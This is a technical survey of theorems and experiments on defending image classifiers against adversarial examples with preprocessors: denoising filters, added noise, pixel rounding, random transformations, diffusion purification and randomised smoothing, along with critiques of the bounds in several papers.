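The algorithm goes through the coordinates in order. It replaces a value only when doing so sufficiently changes the chance that the completed input falls in the target region, given the coordinates already settled. It can estimate this chance by filling in the remaining coordinates at random many times and testing the results.

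If the region has probability μ, the attack succeeds on all but a fraction δ of inputs and changes at most a constant times √(n·ln(1/(μδ))) coordinates, which matches the existence theorem up to the constant. It runs in time polynomial in n, 1/μ and 1/δ. An earlier attack by two of the same researchers required μ to be well above 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 coordinates. The newer attack has no such threshold, so a preprocessor that cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.1% slows the attack by some polynomial factor but doesn't stop it.

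The attacker wants an error close to the original input, but most of the random completions are far from it. Etesami and colleagues proved that any efficient algorithm of this general kind has to test distant inputs. They also proved that an algorithm that fixes all its tests in advance needs exponentially many, so an efficient attacker has to choose tests based on earlier answers.

These conditions are hard to meet for images. The first fails because pixels are not independent. The third requires the attacker to know both the correct label and the classifier's answer for every input the algorithm tests. A white-box attacker can run C∘D on any input, but the correct label of a random completion may be hard to determine. The result therefore shows that computational difficulty does not protect classifiers on concentrated product distributions. It does not provide an attack on photographs,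 for which gradient methods already work well in practice.

### When finding errors is too hard

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) shows that, for at least some learning problems, errors can exist near most inputs even though no attacker with realistic computing power can find them. Cryptography relies on the same idea, since a code that nobody can break in practice is secure even if an attacker with unlimited time could break it.

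Suppose each legitimate input is a 10,000-bit message followed by a 512-bit digital signature, with all messages equally likely. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. Strings with invalid signatures have no correct label, and the classifier refuses them. If the classifier gets 1% of messages wrong, half of all inputs are within 117 message bits and 512 signature bits of an input it misclassifies. But an attacker without the key can't compute the signature for the altered message.

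This doesn't contradict the attack of Etesami and colleagues, because the signature depends on the message, so the inputs don't follow a product distribution. More generally, any problem that is robust only because of computational difficulty must violate a condition of their theorem, limit the attacker to a smaller budget, or have an extremely small error rate.

The 2019 construction likewise modifies a natural learning problem. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* leaves open whether the same protection is available for natural problems such as image classification. It also proves that, conversely, any non-trivial robustness that holds only against computationally bounded attackers requires some computationally hard problem. Nobody has identified such a problem for an ordinary image classifier with a denoiser in front.

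### Defences, watermarks and transferable attacks

Computational difficulty can also help the attacker. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker and a defender whose circuits are limited in size. No perturbation budget limits the attacker, but its queries must be computationally indistinguishable from natural inputs, meaning no circuit within the defender's limit can tell the two apart with more than a small advantage over guessing.

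They proved that for every learning task, at least one of the following exists:

- A defence: the defender trains a classifier with a low error rate and can either answer the attacker's queries with few errors or detect the attack, without raising false alarms on natural inputs.
- A watermark: the owner of a classifier can produce queries that anyone who copied it will get wrong, while someone who trained their own model can answer them.
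- A transferable attack: the attacker can produce queries on which every defender within the limit makes many errors, whatever model the defender trains.

If circuits of size S are enough to learn the task, the defence uses circuits of a size proportional to S but is guaranteed only against attackers with circuits somewhat smaller than √S. Głuch and colleagues derive a rule of thumb from this: against an attacker with computing budget T, a defender with a budget of about T² can build a defence if one exists under their assumptions. In the transferable attack, both sides have circuits of size S.

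The proof treats watermarking as a game in which one player designs a watermark and the other tries to remove it, each choosing among all circuits within its limit. Because the number of circuits is finite, the game has an equilibrium, a pair of (possibly random) strategies where neither player gains by switching alone. If the remover does well enough at the equilibrium, its strategy can serve as the basis of a defence. Otherwise the designer's strategy gives a watermark or a transferable attack. The formal statement is slightly weaker, because it guarantees that one of these exists only for a certain share of input sizes, not for all large ones.

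A transferable attack would defeat any preprocessor D within the size limit, because the attack has to work however the defender computes the answers, including with C∘D. No filter within the limit could reliably flag the attack's queries either, because they have to be indistinguishable from natural inputs.

In an example by Głuch and colleagues, the inputs are points on a circle, and the label depends on which side of a hidden line through the centre a point lies. Half of the points are readable, and the rest are encrypted with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a program compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The attacker estimates the line with an error rate of μ, picks a random point close to it, and encrypts that point. Half of the time, the attacker sends an ordinary readable point instead, to match the natural mixture.

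The defender can't tell an encrypted point near the line from any other encrypted point. The attacker needs computation of the order of 1/μ to learn the line with an error rate of μ. A defender limited to computation of the order of 1/μ² can only get its error rate on natural inputs down to about 10μ². If μ = 1%, the defender's error rate is about 0.1% on natural inputs, but about 10% on points near the line and about 5% on the attacker's queries overall. That 5% is about fifty times its error rate on natural inputs, even though the defender has far more computing power than the attacker.

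The example is artificial, and it falls outside the ordinary classification setting of the main theorem because each encrypted input has many valid encrypted answers. Głuch and colleagues also proved that any task with a transferable attack contains a cryptographic ingredient, a pair of distributions that are easy to sample from and statistically very different but that no circuit within the limit can tell apart. It isn't known whether image classification has this property.

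Simple tasks can be defended against attackers with unlimited computing power. Głuch and colleagues proved that if a task has VC dimension d, meaning that d is the largest number of inputs its rules can label in every possible way, then a defence of size polynomial in d/μ is enough. That defence works by detecting suspicious queries, an option C∘D lacks because it must return a label for every input.

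## Theorems about simple filters and random transformations

Theorems that cover every preprocessor help little in judging a particular one. To prove something about one kind of preprocessor, researchers have to state what D does to an image, and often how the images or the errors are arranged. These assumptions replace the condition that D creates no new errors, which already implied most of the lemma's conclusion. They are also easier to check because they concern pixels and distances.

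### The errors around one image

Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, study which arrangements of errors a filter can remove and which ones random noise can remove. They start from a single image x that the classifier gets right, and define its adversarial volume, V_a(x), as the volume of the set

{z : ‖z − x‖ ≤ r, C(z) ≠ h(z), h(z) = C(x)},

where r is the attacker's budget and h(z) is the label a person would give z. If people's labels are the ground truth, this is the part of M_C within reach of x. The last condition leaves out points where the change has altered the true label, so truth proximity is part of the definition.

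The ideal filter D in their model is smooth and meets two further conditions:

- It leaves clean images alone: D(x) = x.
- It damps every deviation e from a clean image: ‖D(x + e) − D(x)‖ < ‖e‖.

Read literally, these two conditions conflict, because a filter that leaves two clean images unchanged also preserves the distance between them. The second condition can apply only to deviations away from the clean images. The filter then does not correct misclassified clean images, and the model has none by assumption. Stalder and colleagues also concede that every real filter violates the first condition.

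Near x, a smooth filter acts almost like its Jacobian matrix J, turning a deviation a into J·a. To make the filter output x + a, the attacker must submit x + J⁻¹a, where J⁻¹ is the inverse of J. Let λ_min and λ_max be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of J, the factors by which it multiplies deviations in the directions it damps most and least. If J is symmetric, the attacker's change must be between 1/λ_max and 1/λ_min times as long as a. For example, a filter that halves every deviation doubles the change the attacker needs. This puts errors near the edge of the attacker's budget out of reach, though errors close to x may remain reachable.

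The worst arrangement for a filter is therefore one that comes as close to the image as possible. Stalder and colleagues assume that the errors connect to the outside of the ball and that the decision boundary curves no more sharply than a limit c. The errors can't form an infinitely thin thread, so the worst shape is a cylinder of radius 1/√c that starts at the edge and points at x. If S is the volume of its cross-section, its length is V_a(x)/S and its tip lies r − V_a(x)/S from x. The filter pushes the tip outwards by a factor of at most 1/λ_min, so an attack survives if

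V_a(x) ≥ r(1 − λ_min)·S.

With a budget of 1 and a filter that halves every deviation, a cylinder of length 0.5 is enough. In thousands of dimensions, S has a tiny volume unless the cylinder is very wide, so errors that occupy very little volume can defeat the filter.

An attack can succeed if the inequality holds. The image may still be vulnerable if it doesn't, because the cylinder may lie in a direction that the filter damps less. Guaranteeing safety would require λ_max in place of λ_min. But the filter doesn't damp deviations towards neighbouring clean images at all, so λ_max is 1 wherever such neighbours exist, and the guarantee then shows no benefit from the filter.

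Stalder and colleagues add that the filter multiplies the adversarial volume by at most |det J|·(r − V_a(x)/S)/r, where det J is the product of the eigenvalues. They justify this factor in one sentence, and its dependence on the determinant seems to be backwards. The determinant measures how much the filter shrinks a set. But the defended classifier's errors are the preimage of the original classifier's errors under the filter, and a filter that shrinks sets enlarges their preimages.

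Suppose that x is the centre of a circle of radius 1, that the filter halves every deviation from x, and that the errors fill a strip 0.2 wide running from the edge to a point 0.3 from the centre. The strip has an area of 0.14. The formula limits the area after filtering to about 0.01, but the defended classifier is actually wrong on a strip 0.4 wide that begins 0.6 from the centre and has an area of 0.16. The filter has doubled the distance to the nearest error, which is a gain, but it has also increased the area of the errors.

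### Gaussian noise

A preprocessor can also add a random Gaussian amount to every pixel value. The attacker submits x + a without knowing the draw, and succeeds only if the noisy result is still an error. Small amounts of noise are likelier than large ones, so the worst arrangement of a given volume is a ball of errors centred on x + a. Let ρ be the radius of a ball with volume V_a(x), and let σ² be the total variance of the noise, the variance per value times the number of values. The bound, with Φ again the cumulative normal distribution, is

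Pr(attack succeeds) ≤ 1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ).

This formula gives the probability that a single normal variable falls within ρ of its mean, which is the wrong distribution for an image. The noise added to a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and its length is nearly always within 4% of σ. A ball of radius 1.1σ therefore almost always contains the noise, although the formula limits the attacker's success to 73%. A ball of radius 0.9σ almost never contains it, although the formula allows 63%. The formula is not a valid bound for large balls, but noise does defeat errors confined to small balls or thin threads, and it does fail against large balls.

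The worst case for a filter is a thin thread of misclassified points that reaches almost to the image, but random noise moves the attacked image off the thread. The worst case for noise is a large misclassified ball at the edge of the attack budget. An attacked image inside the ball can stay misclassified when noise is added, but a filter pushes the ball out of the attacker's reach. An attacker facing both defences therefore needs a misclassified region that is both close to the image and thick. If the region's total volume is fixed, extending a cylinder from the ball towards the image leaves less volume for the ball.

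The theory is less clear about whether to filter or add noise first. Stalder and colleagues argue that filtering first leaves the attacker a smaller ball, but they mistakenly take the reciprocal of a determinant below 1 to be below 1 too. With that corrected, their formula gives a smaller ball when noise is added first, which is also the order they recommend for accuracy on unaltered images.

### What the combination achieved

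To test the theory, Stalder and colleagues used ten passes of a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving more weight to those that are near and similar in colour. This smooths texture but keeps edges. The noise had a variance of 0.032 per colour value. The table shows the accuracy of a standard convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Both attacks could change each value by at most 0.03, and the second averaged its gradients over random draws of the noise (expectation over transformation).

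| Preprocessor | Unaltered images | L∞ attack | Noise-averaged L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% |

Noise followed by the filter gained 36.2 points under the L∞ attack, while the gains from using each alone add up to 26.1. The combination also gained more than the sum under the noise-averaged attack, but not under an L2 attack. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, noise alone did about as well as the combination under the L∞ attack (38.2% and 37.9%).

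Stalder and colleagues trained the network from scratch for each row, with that row's preprocessor in place. The rows therefore compare different classifiers and don't show which inputs an unchanged C would have gained or lost. Earlier work they cite had found that training on noisy images can by itself make a network more robust. The attacks were also light, with ten steps for the L∞ attack and 50 steps of two draws each for the noise-averaged one.

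The figures don't fit the theory closely either. Noise of this variance moves a CIFAR-10 picture by a Euclidean distance of about 9.9, and the L2 attacks moved it by at most 0.51. Any ball of errors inside that budget would be too small for the noisy picture to land in, so attacks should almost never succeed. Yet the L2 attack cut the accuracy of the network with noise from 68.5% to 49.6%. With noise, errors far outside the budget matter, and the adversarial volume doesn't include them. Stalder and colleagues infer from the small gain for the filter alone that thin threads of errors are always present to some degree, but they describe this as qualitative and untested.

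They also combined the preprocessor with adversarial training in larger networks and tested these with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. One network's accuracy rose from 64.40% to 73.08%. The largest reached 74.32%, above the 73.71% of the best published model, but its accuracy was only 73.00% when the attack averaged over the noise. The published model has no noise, so the fairer comparison is between 73.00% and 73.71%, which puts the new network slightly behind. However, the new network was smaller and needed far less training.

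The preprocessor's large advantage at budgets above 8/255 disappeared under a further attack that computed its gradients through the filter alone, without the noise. Stalder and colleagues attribute that advantage to gradient masking, meaning that the earlier attacks relied on misleading gradients from the filter. Some gain remained at every budget they considered most relevant.

### Rounding pixel values

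Pixel discretisation allows a cleaner proof. It rounds each pixel to the nearest entry in a short list of permitted values, called codewords, before the picture reaches the classifier. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes a model of images in which this works. Every pixel starts as one of a few true codewords, any two of which are at least Γ apart, and random noise then moves it by at most Γ/8.

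Suppose that the defender's list contains a codeword within ν of each true one, and that the attacker can move each pixel by at most ε. An attacked pixel then lies at most Γ/8 + ε + ν from its own codeword and at least 7Γ/8 − ε − ν from any other. Its own codeword is the nearest whenever

ε + ν < 3Γ/8.

Rounding then gives the same picture with and without the attack, so any classifier applied afterwards must give both the same label. This holds for every attack within the budget, including one designed to defeat the rounding. The label is also correct if the classifier tolerates changes of ν, the maximum error in the defender's codewords. By the inequality, whenever ν is below Γ/16, a classifier that withstands changes of ν becomes immune to changes of up to 5ν, which is the reported fivefold gain.

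The algorithm chooses codewords by repeatedly taking the most common pixel value in the training images and deleting every value within a set distance of it. Pixels in the model cluster tightly around the true codewords, so the chosen codewords approximate them well.

Handwritten digits nearly fit the model because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Γ is therefore about 1, and the inequality allows changes of up to about 0.37. For example, a white pixel that an attacker darkens by 0.3 still rounds to white. The grey pixels at the edges of strokes break the assumption, since a small change can make a value of 0.4 round to 1 instead of 0.

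Colour photographs have no such clusters. The picture loses its content if there are few codewords, and the codewords are close together if there are many. If the 256 levels of a colour value were equally common, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could push about 6% of values across a boundary with two bins, 44% with eight, and 94% with sixteen. The table shows what happened when the researchers rounded each colour value and left a normally trained classifier unchanged. Their attack accounted for the rounding with a smooth approximation of it.

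| Dataset | Levels per value | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 256 (no rounding) | 99.17% | 0.00% |
| MNIST | 2 | 98.76% | 75.39% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 (no rounding) | 95.01% | 4.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 92.71% | 6.72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 83.66% | 9.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 38.30% | 18.05% |

Choosing codewords from the data didn't help on CIFAR-10, where 300 of them gave 91.30% accuracy on unaltered images and 7.60% under attack. Retraining the classifier on pictures with two levels per value gave 80.38% and 46.44%. An adversarially trained network without rounding was about as accurate under attack, at 45.50%, and more accurate on unaltered images, at 87.25%.

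The proof depends on the assumption about clusters, which a defender can check by counting pixel values before building the defence. The paper also proposes a certificate, based on the same idea, that gives a lower bound on accuracy for particular images and a particular budget.

### When the preprocessor is random

Rounding always returns the same output for the same picture. A random preprocessor draws a parameter θ, such as an angle of rotation, each time it runs, so an input no longer lies simply inside or outside the misclassified region. It has a probability of error:

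e(x) = Pr_θ[C(D_θ(x)) ≠ y(x)].

For a fixed preprocessor, e(x) is always 0 or 1, and M_(C∘D) is the set of inputs where e(x) = 1. For a random preprocessor, the average of e(x) over natural inputs replaces P(M_(C∘D)), and an input can be partly repaired or partly broken. A partly broken input is dangerous if the attacker can retry. If e(x) = 0.2 and each attempt uses an independent random draw, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 98.8%.

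The defender can instead run the preprocessor many times and return the most common label. With two labels and enough draws, this vote is wrong exactly where e(x) is above one half, so the classifier again has an ordinary misclassified region.

*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) connects the protection that a random preprocessor gives to the classifier's invariance. A classifier C is invariant to a random preprocessor D_θ if C(D_θ(x)) = C(x) for every input x and every draw of θ. The defended classifier is then the same function as C, so the preprocessor corrects none of C's errors and every attack on C still works. Defenders nevertheless train classifiers towards invariance by showing them transformed images, because the random changes would otherwise reduce accuracy too much.

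The theoretical setting has one-dimensional inputs and two equally likely labels, −1 and +1. Inputs with label y follow a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1. The undefended classifier returns the sign of x. The preprocessor adds a random number θ with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, which shifts the inputs and makes them noisier. Retraining moves the cut-off k from 0 to 1 to compensate for the shift. A majority vote over random draws of θ then averages out the noise, so the defended classifier again returns the sign of x.

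Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. The table's figures for ε = 1 come from their *Appendix* or follow directly from its formulas. The figures for ε = 0.5 come from putting the smaller budget into the same formulas.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 1 | All inputs right under attack, ε = 1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 | All inputs right under attack, ε = 0.5 |
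|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, k = 0 | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, k = 1 | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Random shift, k = 1, majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Their theorem states that, in this setting, the defence provides strictly less robustness as the classifier becomes more invariant. At the values they assume, ε = 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for θ, moving the cut-off k makes one label easier to attack and the other harder by the same amount, so exactly half of all inputs survive the attack whatever the value of k. Robust accuracy is therefore one half divided by accuracy. As k moves from 0 to 1, both invariance and accuracy rise, so robust accuracy falls.

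The apparent protection thus comes entirely from the denominator. The random shift makes the classifier wrong on many inputs that an attack would have changed anyway, and robust accuracy excludes inputs that are misclassified without an attack. At the smaller budget, the defence raises robust accuracy but lowers the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack from 69.1% to 60.9%. Nguyen and colleagues count existing errors against the classifier, so such a defence would make robustness worse by their definition. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the observed robustness to errors that the randomness introduces.

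### Experiments on the trade-off

The trade-off also appeared in real networks. Gao and colleagues tested BaRT, a defence that applies several randomly chosen image transformations in a row, using up to six transformations on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They measured accuracy by a vote over 500 random draws and used an attack that took the defence into account, with a budget of 8/255. Fine-tuning the network on transformed images brought its accuracy back above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. At that rate, the network classifies almost no images correctly under attack, so the rise was not only an effect of having more correctly classified images in the denominator.

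Randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise and takes a vote on the predictions, showed the same pattern less strongly. With a noise level of 0.3 or more, attacks aimed at a chosen wrong label almost always failed before fine-tuning but succeeded much more often afterwards.

These results are compatible with the gains that Stalder and colleagues found for networks trained with noise. The fine-tuning experiments compare one defence before and after the network adapts to it, while the ablation compares the defence with a network that had no preprocessor. In the toy setting, too, the retrained classifier has higher robust accuracy than the undefended one until the vote removes the difference.

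Many random defences fail for the simpler reason that they aren't random enough. Gao and colleagues rotated 1,000 ImageNet pictures by random angles of up to 90 degrees either way. PGD succeeded on every picture, both with 50 steps and no averaging and with ten steps that each averaged over five random rotations. They then repeated published attacks on five earlier defences, including random cropping and random rescaling, with the averaging switched off. The attacks still succeeded in 96.1% to 100% of cases. Against random rescaling, the attack used 200 gradient computations instead of the original 30,000. When the step size is small, the successive steps of an ordinary attack already average over the randomness.

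Averaging over several random draws at each step helped the attack when the randomness was strong. Against randomised smoothing with a noise level of 0.5, an attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each. Both attacks used the same number of gradient computations.

Gao and colleagues say their analysis covers diffusion purifiers, but they did not test one. They suggest that future defences should randomise only attacked inputs, so that a classifier can be stable on clean images without becoming stable on attacked ones. Existing random defences make attacks harder for someone who can send only a few queries and doesn't know the transformations. An attacker who works out the transformations can average over them on their own computer, unless the defender keeps changing them.

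## Diffusion denoisers and certified guarantees for an unchanged classifier

Diffusion purification is a random preprocessor, like the ones Gao and colleagues analysed, but it contains a generative model of natural images. It is hard to prove that an image keeps its class when the defender adds noise and the model removes it, and the proofs that come closest assume a perfect model. If the defender also classifies many noisy copies and takes a majority vote, a different theorem gives a certificate for each input without assuming anything about the model.

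### Adding noise and removing it

Nie and colleagues call their method DiffPure. It processes an incoming image x_a in three steps:

1. The defender scales the image down a little and adds Gaussian noise, which gives x_t = √α·x_a + √(1−α)·z. Here z is an independent standard normal draw for every pixel value, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion time t runs from 0 to 1.
2. The diffusion model runs backwards from time t to 0. At each small step, a neural network estimates the score, the direction in which the probability of the noisy image rises fastest. The program moves the image that way and adds a little fresh noise.
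3. C classifies the result.

Dividing x_t by √α gives x_a plus noise with standard deviation σ = √((1−α)/α) per pixel value, so σ measures how much noise the defender has added. Adversarial changes are small, and *LightPure* (2024) reports that DiffPure needs only 7.5% to 15% of the full number of noise steps, depending on the dataset.

The method relies on a theorem about the distributions of natural and attacked images after both have received the same amount of noise. Nie and colleagues prove that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between these distributions keeps falling as t increases, unless they are already identical. The divergence is zero for identical distributions and grows as samples from them become easier to tell apart.

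For a single image and its attacked version, the divergence after noise is ‖e‖²/(2σ²), where e is the attacker's change. A change of length 0.5 gives a divergence of 2 at σ = 0.25, 0.5 at σ = 0.5 and 0.125 at σ = 1. The divergence between the whole distributions of clean and attacked images after noise is at most the average of ‖e‖²/(2σ²) over the images. With enough noise, the reverse process therefore receives almost the same distribution of inputs whether or not the images were attacked, so the distribution of its outputs must be almost the same too.

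A second theorem limits how far the cleaned image can be from the original. If the score is never longer than C_s/2, the distance is, with high probability, at most

‖e‖ + σ·C_δ + γ·C_s,

where γ grows with t, and C_δ is at least √(2n) for a picture with n values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, C_δ is at least 78, so noise of σ = 0.25 adds at least 19.6 to the limit. An attacker who changes every value by 8/255 moves the picture by only 1.7. The limit is smallest when the defender adds no noise, because it is then just ‖e‖. It is a reason to avoid too much noise, but it does not prove that purification ever brings an image closer to the original. Neither theorem gives the best amount of noise.

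### Noise also brings the classes together

The divergence theorem holds for any two sufficiently regular starting distributions, so it applies to pictures of cats and pictures of dogs as well as to clean and attacked images. Cat and dog pictures usually differ much more than an image and its attacked version, so it takes more noise to make their distributions similar.

Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) conclude in *NADD* that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the cleaned image belongs to the same class as the original. They call a change of class a purification error. They illustrate it with a distribution on a line with one peak at 1 and another at −1, where a noisy sample that started at 1 can end up at −1.

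We can calculate how often this happens if each peak is a single point, both points are equally likely and the reverse process is perfect. The table compares a clean input at 1 with one that an attacker moved from 1 to 0.5.

| Noise σ | Divergence between clean and attacked input | Clean input returns to −1 | Attacked input returns to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3% | 18% |
| 1 | 0.125 | 22% | 35% |
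| 2 | 0.03 | 40% | 45% |

The classifier's accuracy on the attacked input gets closer to its accuracy on the clean one, as the theorem requires. But both are approaching the accuracy of a coin toss, and the gap closes mainly because accuracy on the clean input falls.

The defender can't reliably tell the diffusion model which class to aim for. The only information about the class comes from a classifier's prediction on the incoming image, and the attacker has chosen that image to make the prediction wrong. *NADD* instead keeps the cleaned image within a band of distances from the incoming one. This allows more noise, but limiting the distance doesn't guarantee the cleaned image's class.

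### The robust region under an ideal purifier

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, work out exactly which inputs a perfect purifier returns to the right class. Their starting point is Bayes' rule. If the exact reverse process starts from x_a (suitably scaled) at noise level σ, it returns the image x with a probability density proportional to

p(x)·exp(−‖x − x_a‖²/(2σ²)),

where p(x) is the density of natural images at x. The output is therefore likely to be an image that is both common and close to x_a. To get a fixed preprocessor D, they let D(x_a) be the single image for which this product is largest.

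They define the robust region of a class as the set of inputs whose cleaned versions C assigns to that class. This is the preimage form again. The inputs of the class outside this region are the errors of C∘D.

Let x₀ be an image with the right label and x₁ one with a wrong label. Taking logarithms of the product above, the terms in ‖x_a‖² cancel, and x₀ beats x₁ exactly when

(x_a − x₀)·(x₁ − x₀) < σ²·ln(p(x₀)/p(x₁)) + ½‖x₁ − x₀‖².

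The left side is linear in x_a, so this condition picks out a half-space. For x₀ to beat every wrong image, x_a must lie in all the corresponding half-spaces. Their intersection is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. x_a may also return to any other image with the right label, so the robust region is the union of these convex sets, one for each correctly labelled image.

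Suppose only two points on a line matter, a right-class point at 0 and a wrong-class point at 4. The condition becomes

x_a < 2 + σ²·ln(p(0)/p(4))/4.

| Noise variance σ² | Density at 0 relative to density at 4 | Inputs returned to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | equal | below 2 |
| 1 | ten times higher | below 2.58 |
| 1 | ten times lower | below 1.42 |
| 4 | ten times higher | below 4.30 |
| 4 | ten times lower | below −0.30 |

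With equal densities, the boundary is the midpoint. When the right class is denser, noise moves the boundary away from it, so more noise gives more protection. When the right class is a tenth as dense, the boundary moves past the clean point, 0, at any variance above 3.47. At a variance of 4, for example, C labels 0 correctly, but D turns 0 into 4, so 0 belongs to the newly broken set N. In general, D relabels a clean image x₀ if there is a wrong-class image x₁ with a higher density and σ² exceeds ‖x₁ − x₀‖²/(2·ln(p(x₁)/p(x₀))). The natural images most at risk are unusual members of their class that resemble common members of another.

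The union can be much larger than the part around the original input. Suppose the right class has points at 0 and 3 and the wrong class has a point at 5, all equally dense. Inputs below 2.5 are closer to 0 than to 5, and inputs below 4 are closer to 3 than to 5, so everything below 4 is safe. If an attacker moves an input from 0 to 3.5, the denoiser returns it to 3, where it still gets the right label.

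The exact reverse process never returns an image where p is zero, so the frozen classifier C's errors in regions that contain no natural images become harmless, but its errors on natural images remain.

Real purifiers fall short of this ideal because the network only estimates the score. Xiao and colleagues prove that the divergence between the ideal and the actual output equals a version of the training loss, so the two match exactly only if that loss is zero. Nobody knows p for photographs, so nobody can compute the region. Even if p were known, finding the largest ball around an image that fits inside the union would typically be NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known.

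Choosing the densest image is also an idealisation, because the real process draws its output at random. With a variance of 1 and the right class ten times denser, an input of 2.5 lies inside the safe region, but a single run returns it to 0 only 58% of the time. DensePure therefore runs the reverse process many times and takes a majority vote on the labels. The vote can still differ from the theory. If one right-class image of density 10 and 20 wrong-class images of density 1 are all the same distance from the input, the right-class image is the densest, but the wrong class would win the vote.

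### Randomised smoothing

Xiao and colleagues get their certificates from randomised smoothing, a method that works for any classifier, rather than from their region. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines a smoothed classifier g from a base classifier f. For an input x, g returns the label that f gives most often to x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel value.

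Let p_A be the probability that f gives the noisy input the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The theorem guarantees that g gives the same label to every input within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

from x. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.64.

The proof is short when there are only two labels. Suppose an attacker moves x by δ, and the defender knows only that f returns the common label with probability p_A around x. Among all classifiers with this probability, the one for which it falls most after the move has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Half-spaces were similarly the extreme case for Gaussian inputs in the section on high dimensions. For this worst classifier, the probability of the common label falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖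 is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a change of 0.3 lowers the probability from 90% to no less than 75%. Cohen and colleagues also prove that this radius can't be enlarged without further knowledge about f, because the worst classifier is consistent with everything the defender has measured.

The premises differ in kind from those of the earlier theorems. The Gaussian distribution describes the noise that the defender adds, not the photographs. The classifier f can be any network with any preprocessor in front. The defender can estimate the remaining quantities, p_A and p_B, by adding noise to x many times and counting the labels.

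Sampling gives bounds that hold with a chosen confidence, and the number of samples limits the radius. If f gives the same label to all of 10,000 noisy copies, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.9993, which certifies a radius of about 0.80 when σ = 0.25. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to about 0.95. Larger certificates need more noise, which makes the image harder to classify. Predicting a label also requires a vote among noisy copies, and the usual procedure abstains if the two leading labels are too close in votes.

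Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, solve the formula for σ to find how much noise is enough for purification. If the attacker's change has length ‖e‖, σ must be at least 2‖e‖/(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). For a change of 0.5 and the probabilities above, that is 0.39. They prove that a classifier that ignores the overall scale of the pixel values will then most often give the noisy attacked image its original label, whereas the divergence theorem does not cover the label.

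But the proof assumes that the original class leads by the same margin at every noise level. If the diffusion process runs to its end, the image is almost pure noise and the label can hardly depend on the original picture, so the assumption can't hold for images of two different classes. The guarantee also covers only the noisy image, not the diffusion model that cleans it afterwards.

### Certifying a frozen classifier

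An ordinary network is a poor base for smoothing because it was not trained on heavily noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* smoothed a standard ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50, and could certify the correct label at a radius of 0.5 for only 4% of the test images, a percentage called the certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues had addressed this by training the classifier on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* instead leaves the classifier C unchanged and applies the theorem to f = C∘D, where D is a trained denoiser. Certified accuracy rose to 33%, or to 31% when the researchers trained D using substitute networks, without access to the weights of C. A classifier trained on noisy images reached 52% in the same comparison.

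The guarantee applies to the smoothed version of C∘D, while C itself is as easy to attack as before. The denoiser's task is simpler than in earlier defences because it only has to remove Gaussian noise, not detect adversarial changes.

The researchers tried two training goals for D. One rewards an output that resembles the clean image. The other, which they call stability, rewards an output that C labels the same way as the clean image, and this worked better. If D met the stability goal perfectly, the smoothed classifier would copy C's label on every natural training image, including the wrong ones. Stability training is therefore a way to enlarge the area around each image where the prediction is constant, and has little to do with correcting C's mistakes.

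Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a publicly available diffusion model, without changing the model or the classifier. They chose the diffusion time at which the model's noise level equals σ and used the model to estimate the clean image in a single step. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at several Euclidean radii, using the best noise level for each radius.

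| Method | Classifier frozen? | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | no | 49.0% | 37.0% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| Best classifier trained for smoothing, before diffusion | no | 57.0% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| *Denoised Smoothing* | yes | 33.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | yes | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
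| DensePure | yes | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |

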